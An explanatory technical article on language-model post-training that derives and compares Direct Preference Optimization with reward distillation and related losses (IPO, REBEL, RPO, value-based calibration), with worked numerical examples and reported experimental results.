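# Training a language model on reward scores or on pairwise preferences: how the two compare

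## Preferences, rewards and the policy that both methods aim at

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further on judgments about which responses are good. They call this stage alignment or post-training. Two ways of doing this need only a fixed collection of prompts and responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the model to pairs of responses in which someone marked the better one. Reward distillation adjusts the model until its probabilities reflect the scores from a scorer, which researchers often call an oracle. Most oracles learned to score from the same kind of human preferences that DPO uses, so a comparison of the two methods means little without knowing where the oracle came from and how many labels it was trained on. Both methods aim at the same ideal trained model, whose formula can be derived in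 a few lines of algebra.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write this probability as $\pi(y\mid x)$. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned from written examples to follow instructions. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

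A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark on the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Response A explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B only mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A. Annotators need not be people, and Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of the same course that most modern DPO training uses preferences from a strong language model.

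The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to numbers. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the rewards as follows:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The true reward is the function $r$ that generates people's actual choices, and nobody can observe it directly. If the true reward of A exceeds that of B by 1, the preference probability is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 would choose A. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation. It cannot, for instance, represent people who tend to prefer A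 to B, B to C and C to A.

Developers use the same formula to train an explicit reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: take a language model and add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training then adjusts this model $r_\phi$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing

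$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. Equal scores cost 0.69, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction costs 1.31. Developers typically go through the preference data only once, Lambert notes, because the model overfits with more passes.

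### The objective and its solution

High scores alone make a poor goal. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that plain reward maximization inevitably collapses the policy into a degenerate distribution, in the simplest case one that gives the top-scoring response every time. A learned reward model is also less accurate on text unlike the text it learned from. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

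$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, one can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each response and the reference policy's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree on every response and positive otherwise. It becomes large when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never would. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

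In the example of the two answers about the sky, suppose that the reference policy gives only these two, with probability 0.5 each. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, the reward of A be 1 and that of B be 0. A policy identical to the reference has an average reward of 0.5 and no KL penalty, so its objective is 0.5. A policy that always answers A has an average reward of 1, but its KL divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which reduces the objective to about 0.65. The policy that maximizes the objective answers A with a probability between 0.5 and 1.

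To find it, write the penalty inside the average and combine the two terms into one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence, between the policy and a version of the reference policy that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products do not sum to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, makes them so:

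$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition the objective takes a compact form, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses for its proof:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. The KL term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. Korbak and Perez interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

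In the example, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{1/0.5}=e^2$, or 7.39. The odds started at 1 to 1, so A ends with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and the objective reaches 0.72. The ideal policy favors A more strongly than the annotators do, who prefer it with probability 0.73. The two probabilities would be equal if $\beta$ were 1. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the factor would be about 22,000 and the policy would almost never answer B.

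With only two responses, $Z$ is easy to compute (it is 4.19), but for a real language model the sum has too many terms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses sampled from the reference policy does not help much, because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average and a sample of ordinary size misses them. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculated that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta$ at 0.1, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

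Two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) does not need $Z$. It trains a reward model, samples responses from the policy, scores each one by its reward minus the KL penalty, and updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with an algorithm such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). This works, but it requires running several large models at once and sampling throughout training.

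### The derivation of DPO

There is a cheaper way around the partition function. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. Subtract the equation for B from the equation for A, and $Z(x)$ disappears:

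$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

Everything on the right is easy to compute, since a language model assigns a probability to any given response. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference between two implicit rewards is the policy margin. In the example, the ideal policy gives A an implicit reward of 0.28 and B one of −0.72. Both are lower than the original rewards of 1 and 0 by $\beta\log Z = 0.72$, so the margin between them is still 1.

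The Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but this difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the policy margin where the reward difference stood in the reward-model loss, and replaced the unknown ideal policy with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

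Here $m_\theta$ is the policy margin between the preferred response and the other one, rearranged so that each logarithm compares the two responses under a single model. Minimizing this loss trains a reward model and a policy together, because the policy is the reward model. Rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt produce the same preferences and the same ideal policy. The paper proves that each family of such rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. Using only rewards of this form therefore does not limit which preferences or ideal policies the rewards can produce.

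Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with a larger weight the more the policy margin favors the other response. In the sky example the weight starts at 0.5. Once the margin reaches 1 in favor of A, a label for A has a weight of 0.27 and a label for B a weight of 0.73. Of 100 annotators, 73 choose A and 27 choose B, so the total weight is about 20 in each direction and the effects cancel. Training therefore settles at a margin of 1, which matches the ideal policy, where A has a probability of 0.88. This balance requires both kinds of label in the right proportion. With only a single label for A, training would keep increasing the margin, which matters for overfitting on finite data.

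The same equation for the reward difference also supports reward distillation. If an oracle supplies the reward difference, one can fit the policy margin to it by regression, without using the Bradley-Terry model.

The closed form predates 2023. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Peters and Schaal from 2007 for it. Rafailov and colleagues added the substitution and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When they trained models to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a simpler task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, a sentiment classifier produced the preference labels and also graded the results. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Since the labels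 came from the same classifier, that result is stronger evidence of how well each algorithm optimizes than of labels being a better signal than scores.

DPO spread quickly after some months of trial and error. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and that finding the right data and settings for DPO took until the fall. Open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used it in 2025. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one.

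### What people mean by an oracle

Theoretical work often uses the true reward itself as the oracle. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) first assume that this reward function is known, then prove that a policy solves the KL-regularized objective if its margins match the reward differences on data that cover every prompt and response. Such a theorem is sound, but it does not show how well the policy performs when the scores only approximate the true reward.

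In practice, the oracle is usually an explicit reward model with frozen parameters. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024), for example, uses "Oracle" to mean a learned model that does not change while the policy trains. Freezing a reward model keeps its scores consistent but does not make them more accurate. If the model learned from too few labels, or from annotators who favored long answers, training on its scores passes the resulting errors on to the policy.

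Experiments can mix the two meanings of "reward", so readers have to check which one applies. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, named it the oracle, and used it to relabel every pair in the dataset. This made the oracle the true reward in their experiment by construction, and they could grade policies with it without asking people. They then trained other reward models on subsets of 30,000 relabeled pairs and distilled the policy from those models' scores, errors included, rather than from the oracle's.

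For mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring. It might compare a final answer with an answer key or run a function against a set of tests, and it usually returns 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026) stress in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that such programs, called verifiers, are fallible, so their scores can differ from the true reward. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct work. In one audit, four configurations of common checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect work. An automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Even a proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture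 the intended problem.

For training purposes, an oracle is any fixed scorer that gives each response a number, even if that number differs from the true reward. Its quality depends on how closely the differences between its scores match the differences in true reward.

### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. Online training samples new responses from the policy as it changes. DPO can run offline because the equation linking reward differences to policy margins holds for any two responses, regardless of their source. Matrenok and colleagues call methods of this type policy fitting. PPO and similar methods instead estimate how the policy's average reward would change, which requires responses sampled from that policy.

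DPO can also run online, though, so the loss does not decide the matter. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only how often the model that generates responses received the latest weights. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and built preference pairs from its correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, as judged by an answer-checking program. The starting model solved 47.4% of a standard test set. DPO on responses from the starting model alone raised this to 53.7%. Updating the generator once every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%, and updating it at every step did no better, at 58.7%. Offline training thus produced a little over half of the total gain, and using reasonably recent responses produced the rest.

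Where the judgments come from and which responses they apply to are therefore independent choices, though people often conflate them. He and colleagues build their analysis on this point. Standard DPO uses human labels directly, but those labels provide little information about other responses. Two-stage RLHF gets feedback on the policy's current responses from a reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Offline reward distillation takes its judgments from an oracle, as two-stage RLHF does, and applies them to a fixed set of responses, as DPO does. It can therefore inherit both the oracle's mistakes and the gaps in the data, but it can use any response the oracle can score, including the many that no annotator compared.

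## Reward distillation: regressing the policy on an oracle's scores

Since the ideal policy's margins equal the reward differences, ordinary regression can fit each policy margin to the score gap, the difference between an oracle's scores for the two responses. Fisch and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-m_\theta(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

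where $r$ is the oracle's score and $m_\theta(y_1,y_2)$ is the policy margin of the first response over the second. The partition function cancels, as it does in DPO. (Regression on single scores has to deal with it in some other way.) Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both the score gap and the margin, which leaves the loss unchanged, so the pairs need no labels.

In the earlier example of two answers about the blue sky, with scores of 1 and 0 and $\beta$ at 0.5, training starts at the reference policy, where the margin is 0 and the loss is 1. The loss reaches zero at a margin of 1, where the policy gives answer A with probability 0.88, the ideal value. If a training step overshoots, the next one pulls the margin back. A single scored pair therefore determines the margin, whereas DPO needs labels preferring each answer in the right proportion. If the oracle had scored the answers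 0.5 and 0, training would have stopped at a probability of 0.73.

Doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving $\beta$, so developers have to tune $\beta$ for each oracle. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100.

### The procedure

The developer first obtains an oracle, usually by training an explicit reward model on preference pairs. The oracle scores every response in the training set once, and the developer stores the scores. Training then runs as it does for DPO, but with the squared loss instead of the logistic one, and the oracle no longer needs to be in memory. The oracle can also be much larger than the policy, because nobody runs it after training. In DPO the policy serves as its own reward model, so the two are always the same size.

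The responses can come from the same pairs that trained the reward model. Distillation then uses the same data as DPO, so any advantage must come from how the reward model generalizes across comparisons. The developer can instead sample any number of new responses and score those.

Fisch and colleagues tested reward distillation on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons of how helpful answers are. With a Gemini model as judge, distillation from a single reward model beat the starting model in 65.6% of cases, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. When the two methods were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time and the rest were ties. Distillation had a clearer advantage when the researchers added a length bias to the training labels.

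### The premises of Theorem 1

The paper's main theoretical result (Fisch et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) is that a policy that minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the KL-regularized objective, for any positive $\beta$. The ideal policy has a loss of zero because its margins equal the reward differences. A squared loss cannot be negative, so every other minimizer must also have a loss of zero, and its margins must match the reward differences on every pair the data cover. If the data cover all pairs, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ can differ from the reward only by a constant for each prompt. Because probabilities sum to 1, this constant must be $-\beta\log Z(x)$, which gives the formula for the ideal policy.

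The premises hold to very different degrees in practice:

- **The reward is finite and deterministic.** A frozen reward model satisfies this. A language model that grades answers by sampling a verdict may give the same answer a 7 one time and an 8 the next. The damage is limited, since a squared loss moves the margin toward the average score gap.
- **The reference policy gives every response some probability.** Language models do this by construction, although most of the probabilities are vanishingly small.
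- **The data cover every prompt and every pair of responses.** No dataset comes close. Typical ones hold between two and a few dozen responses per prompt.
- **The minimum is over all possible policies.** Training searches only the policies that one network can represent, and it usually stops before reaching the minimum.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what goes wrong without coverage. If there are three possible responses and the data contain only two, the loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the probability of the third. In the sky example, the third could be a nonsensical answer C that the oracle never scored. If the reference policy gives all three answers equal probability, a policy with probabilities of 0.74 for A, 0.10 for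 B and 0.16 for C has a loss of practically zero. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.074, 0.010 and 0.916, which gives answer C more than 90% of the time. In practice, developers rely on the network's starting point and on its tendency to treat similar responses alike to avoid this.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives that reliance some theoretical support by analyzing offline training on preference labels under a weaker coverage condition. The condition requires that a learned reward's error on responses from the best attainable policy be at most a constant multiple of its error on the training data. If responses share features that determine their rewards, this can hold even when the best responses never appear in the data. The guarantee also requires that the set of policies contain the best one, so it relaxes the coverage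 premise but leaves the problem of limited networks.

### IPO: regression with the label as the score

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss but no oracle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived it by maximizing the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to one drawn from the data, minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) restates this as the standard objective, with a response's expected win rate against the reference policy's responses as the reward. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a response that everyone prefers must have an infinitely higher reward than its rival.

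Measuring the win rate of every response would take a great many comparisons, but a single label can serve as a noisy estimate. Let $h$ be the policy margin before multiplication by $\beta$, that is, the difference between the two log-ratios. IPO regresses $h$ on $1/\tau$ when the first response won and on 0 when it lost. Each labeled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+h^2\Big]=\Big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

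The last term is a constant, so training moves $h$ toward $1/(2\tau)$ for every labeled pair. Fisch and colleagues point out that this is reward distillation with a score of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. The score gap is then 1 for every pair, so the two losses have the same minimum if $\beta = 2\tau$.

With $\tau$ at 0.5, IPO moves A's probability to 0.73 and no further after a single label for A. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A and 27 choose B, the opposing targets average out and A ends at 0.61. Distillation from the true rewards gave 0.88 with the same penalty weight. The results differ because IPO in effect uses win rates against the reference policy as rewards, and those of A and B differ by only 0.23, while their true rewards differ by 1. IPO also sets the same target whether the preferred answer is slightly better or the other answer is useless. Only further comparisons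 can separate these two cases, whereas an oracle's score gap can do so from the start.

### REBEL: the same regression on fresh responses

One remedy for poor coverage is to collect new responses as the policy changes. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, repeat the regression in rounds. In each round the current policy $\pi_t$ generates one response per prompt. A second response comes from a base distribution, which can be an existing dataset or the current policy again. A reward model scores both, and the next policy minimizes

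$$\Big(\tfrac1\eta\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

This is the distillation loss with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$ and the current policy in place of the reference policy. Because the reference is replaced every round, the changes accumulate. Each round of perfect regression multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, so in the sky example, with $\eta = 2$, A has a probability of 0.88 after one round and 0.98 after two. Unless the reward itself includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, nothing keeps the policy close to it over many rounds.

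The guarantee for REBEL needs less than Theorem 1 does. Assume that in each round the regression has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on responses like those it trained on. Pick any policy for comparison, and let $C$ be the largest ratio between that policy's probability for a response and the base distribution's. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the learned policies has an average reward that falls short of the comparison policy's by no more than the order of

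$$\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}$$

The data only need to cover the policy one hopes to match, and the bound allows the regression to make errors on individual responses. But $C$ can be very large for language models. If the comparison policy gives a response with probability 0.1 and the base distribution gives it once in a billion samples, $C$ is at least 100 million, and the bound is uninformative unless the regression is almost perfect. Like Theorem 1, the bound concerns the reward used in the regression, which may differ from what people prefer.

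Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summarizing Reddit posts, using reward models of the same size as the policies. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people. With policies of 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL won 70.2% of the comparisons, PPO 67.4% and offline DPO 53.7%. The most informative comparison is with iterative DPO, which also sampled fresh responses and used the same reward model, but only to decide which response was better. It won 63.1%, so using the size of the score gap raised the win rate by about 7 points. The difference was similar for smaller policies. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL won 78.1%, practically equal to the 77.6% an earlier study reported for PPO.

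A second experiment compares the losses offline. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a public reward model and kept the best and the worst. They trained one policy on these pairs with DPO and another with one round of REBEL, which is exactly offline reward distillation here because the responses came from the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat answers, the REBEL policy won 48.3% of comparisons after a correction for length, and the DPO policy won 44.9%. Without the correction, they won 41.8% and 41.6%. On the harder benchmark Arena Hard, they scored 34.5 and 34.0. Two more rounds of REBEL raised the AlpacaEval results but lowered the Arena Hard score to 30.0, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting to the training set.

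### Value-based calibration and Reward-aware Preference Optimization

Some prompts produce responses with widely spread scores and others produce responses that score nearly the same. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, adjust for this in a method they call value-based calibration. They divide each score gap by the standard deviation of the scores that the starting model's responses to that prompt received:

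$$\Big(m_\theta(y_1,y_2)-\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sigma(x)}\Big)^2$$

Dividing a prompt's score gaps by the standard deviation of its scores turns a gap of 1 into a target of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 2, and a target of 4 if it is 0.25. The overall scale of the oracle's scores no longer matters, since doubling them also doubles the standard deviation. In effect, each prompt has its own $\beta$, proportional to the spread of its scores. But when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the division magnifies small differences that may only be the oracle's errors.

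Mao and colleagues sampled 8 or 16 responses per prompt and formed all possible pairs (28 or 120). They combined the losses with a formula that gives more weight to the pairs the policy fits worst. They trained their DPO baseline on responses ranked by the same reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, value-based calibration led DPO by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. Two doctoral students who judged a small sample blind also favored value-based calibration. The researchers attribute the larger lead on summaries to a more accurate reward model, which matched human choices 73.3% of the time on summaries and 67.8% on dialogue. Two datasets are weak evidence for that explanation, and the extra weight on badly fitted pairs may account for part of the lead over DPO.

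NVIDIA arrived at a different loss while training its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), a reward model had ranked most of the preference pairs, so score gaps were available that DPO would have thrown away. Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) uses them as follows. The logistic function turns both the policy margin $m$ and the scaled score gap $g$ into preference probabilities, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two:

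$$\sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(m)}+\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(m)}$$

Like the squared loss, the RPO loss is smallest at $m=g$, but its penalty for a given error depends on the score gap. A margin that falls short by 1 gives a squared loss of 1 whatever the gap, but an RPO loss of 0.11 if the gap is 1 and 0.005 if the gap is 5. RPO therefore penalizes errors on close comparisons more than errors about how much worse a clearly bad answer is. As the gap approaches infinity, the RPO loss approaches DPO's.

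NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 with one round of DPO on 160,000 examples and then three rounds of RPO on 300,000. The first round of RPO raised the model's accuracy on a test of following precise instructions from 61.7% to 78.2%, and all three rounds raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 88.5% to 92.3%. NVIDIA did not report a run that continued with DPO on the larger dataset, so the RPO loss may account for only part of these gains.

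The methods differ mainly in the target for the policy margin and in where the responses come from.

| Method | Responses | Target for the policy margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Fixed, labeled | The same for every pair | Squared |
| Reward distillation | Fixed | Score gap | Squared |
| Value-based calibration | Sampled once from the starting model | Score gap divided by the prompt's standard deviation | Squared |
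| RPO, original version | Fixed | Score gap times a constant | KL divergence between preference probabilities |
| REBEL | Fresh in each round | Score gap, with the margin measured from the current policy | Squared |

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) later compared several of these losses under controlled conditions. They treated one large reward model's scores as ground truth, using them to rank and score responses from instruction-tuned Llama 3 models and to grade the trained policies. The table gives each trained policy's win rate, in percent, against the starting model on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

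| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO, offline | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Squared loss, offline | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO, online, scores from the true judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared loss, online, scores from the true judge | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| RPO, online, scores from a learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| Squared loss, online, scores from a learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

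In the offline rows, RPO did no better than DPO and the squared loss did clearly worse, even though both had exact scores from the judge that would grade them, while DPO learned only which response in each pair had the higher score. This conflicts with the results of Gao and of Mao, where squared losses beat DPO on responses scored by the same reward model. It also conflicts with the theory of Agarwal and colleagues, which favors squared losses because they stay steeply curved at large margins, where the logistic loss flattens out. Their small experiment on summaries agreed with that theory, but it compared losses on preference labels, not scores. A few pairs with very large score gaps may have dominated the squared loss in NVIDIA's experiment, which would fit RPO's better result. The 70B figures also come from single runs.

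The last two rows show how much the results depend on the oracle. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on its preferences, online training barely improved on the starting model. They did not try offline distillation from this reward model, so the experiment does not show how that would have compared with DPO.

### Computing costs

DPO needs two models during training, the policy and the frozen reference policy, and it only computes their probabilities for stored responses. Reward distillation also needs one pass to score the responses with a reward model, which must be trained first unless a suitable one already exists. A dataset of 30,000 pairs requires 60,000 scores. Scoring is faster than generation because a reward model processes a 500-token response in one parallel pass, while a policy needs about 500 sequential passes to write it. Neither method generates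 text during training.

Value-based calibration as Mao and colleagues ran it lies in between, because it generates responses only once, before training starts. They generated eight responses to each of 161,000 dialogue prompts, about 1.3 million in total. They chose this arrangement because their hardware was limited and software for fast generation works best with a model whose parameters do not change.

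REBEL generates two responses per prompt in every round and needs the reward model throughout training. PPO also needs a fourth large model, a critic that estimates future reward. In tests with policies of 2.8 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues found that REBEL took less time and memory than PPO, and that DPO took less than both.

### Use in published training recipes

In published training recipes, DPO and online reinforcement learning are common, and offline reward regression is rare. Models trained with DPO include Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3 went through repeated rounds of DPO, each with new preference data. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 is the clearest case of a large model trained offline on score gaps. For a later model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, NVIDIA switched to an online method called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several responses to a prompt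 and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a similar method that also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group.

Reward distillation on fresh samples is equivalent to RLOO, an online reinforcement learning method already in use, so only the offline version of distillation is unusual. For two responses, a gradient step on the squared loss raises the log-probability of the first and lowers that of the second, in proportion to the score gap minus the policy margin. RLOO subtracts a KL penalty from each reward before comparing them, and the difference between the penalized rewards is the same quantity. Sun and colleagues prove the equivalence for any number of responses.

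Sun and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of online training for developers who have a strong reward model or a reliable checking program. For developers with a large budget for human labels, they recommend repeated rounds of offline training, each on newly collected preferences.

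## What a label, a score gap and an absolute score each tell the policy

An oracle's scores for two responses can reach the policy in three forms. A preference label records which score is higher, and a score gap also records by how much. Absolute scores also show whether both responses are good or both are bad. The table shows what each form keeps when an oracle scores three pairs from 0 to 10.

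| Absolute scores | Score gap | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 1 | First response is better |
| 9 and 1 | 8 | First response is better |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | First response is better |

DPO treats the three pairs alike. Regression on score gaps treats the pair scored 9 and 8 the same as the pair scored 2 and 1, although a developer would be happy with either response in the first pair and neither in the second.

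Human labels can recover some of the lost information about the size of the gap because people disagree, and the share who prefer an answer reflects that size. A frozen reward model picks the same winner every time, so collecting more of its labels on the same pair does not recover this information.

### When the level of the scores matters

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change which policy is best, so a response's absolute score matters only relative to the scores of the other responses the policy might give, and a pair includes only two of those responses.

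In the earlier example, the score gap between A and B did not determine the probability of C, a nonsensical answer missing from the training data. With scores of 1, 0 and −1 for the three answers, equal starting probabilities and $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal policy gives A a probability of 0.87, B 0.12 and C 0.02. If the developer knows that $\beta\log Z$ is 0.52, they can subtract it from each score to get target implicit rewards of 0.48 for A and −0.52 for B. These targets fix the probabilities of A and B, which leaves 0.02 for C. A real language model has countless unseen responses, and the targets limit their total probability but don't determine how the policy divides it among them.

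Matrenok and colleagues say they use absolute scores mainly because a policy can reduce a pairwise loss by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the worse one's falls further. The lost probability can move to responses that nobody has scored. If both responses are better than what the policy usually writes, lowering the probability of either is a mistake.

One weakness of absolute scores is that they can include an offset specific to the prompt. An oracle might, for instance, take two points off every answer to a legal question. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes this offset, but a model that learns from absolute scores has to fit it. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for learning a reward function, not a policy, from several scored responses per prompt. Regression on differences removes the error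 caused by the offsets. When the reward function is linear in known features, however, it can also make the estimates noisier, and neither method is always better.

Some oracles are also better at comparing than at scoring. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes an online method that judges responses against a list of criteria. The trained model averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks when the rewards came from comparing responses, and 57.9 when they came from scoring each response independently.

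### Why estimating the partition function fails

To regress on single scores, one needs $\beta\log Z$ for every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues point out that $Z$ depends only on how the scores of the reference policy's responses are distributed:

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, an estimate $\hat Z$ from $n$ sampled responses has, for large $n$, an error of

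$$\mathrm{std}\big(\beta\log\hat Z\big)\approx\beta\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}{n}}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential is $e^{100}$, so $n$ must be at least of that order. The earlier figure of about $10^{40}$ samples comes from this calculation, but it is low, since $e^{100}$ is closer to $10^{43}$.

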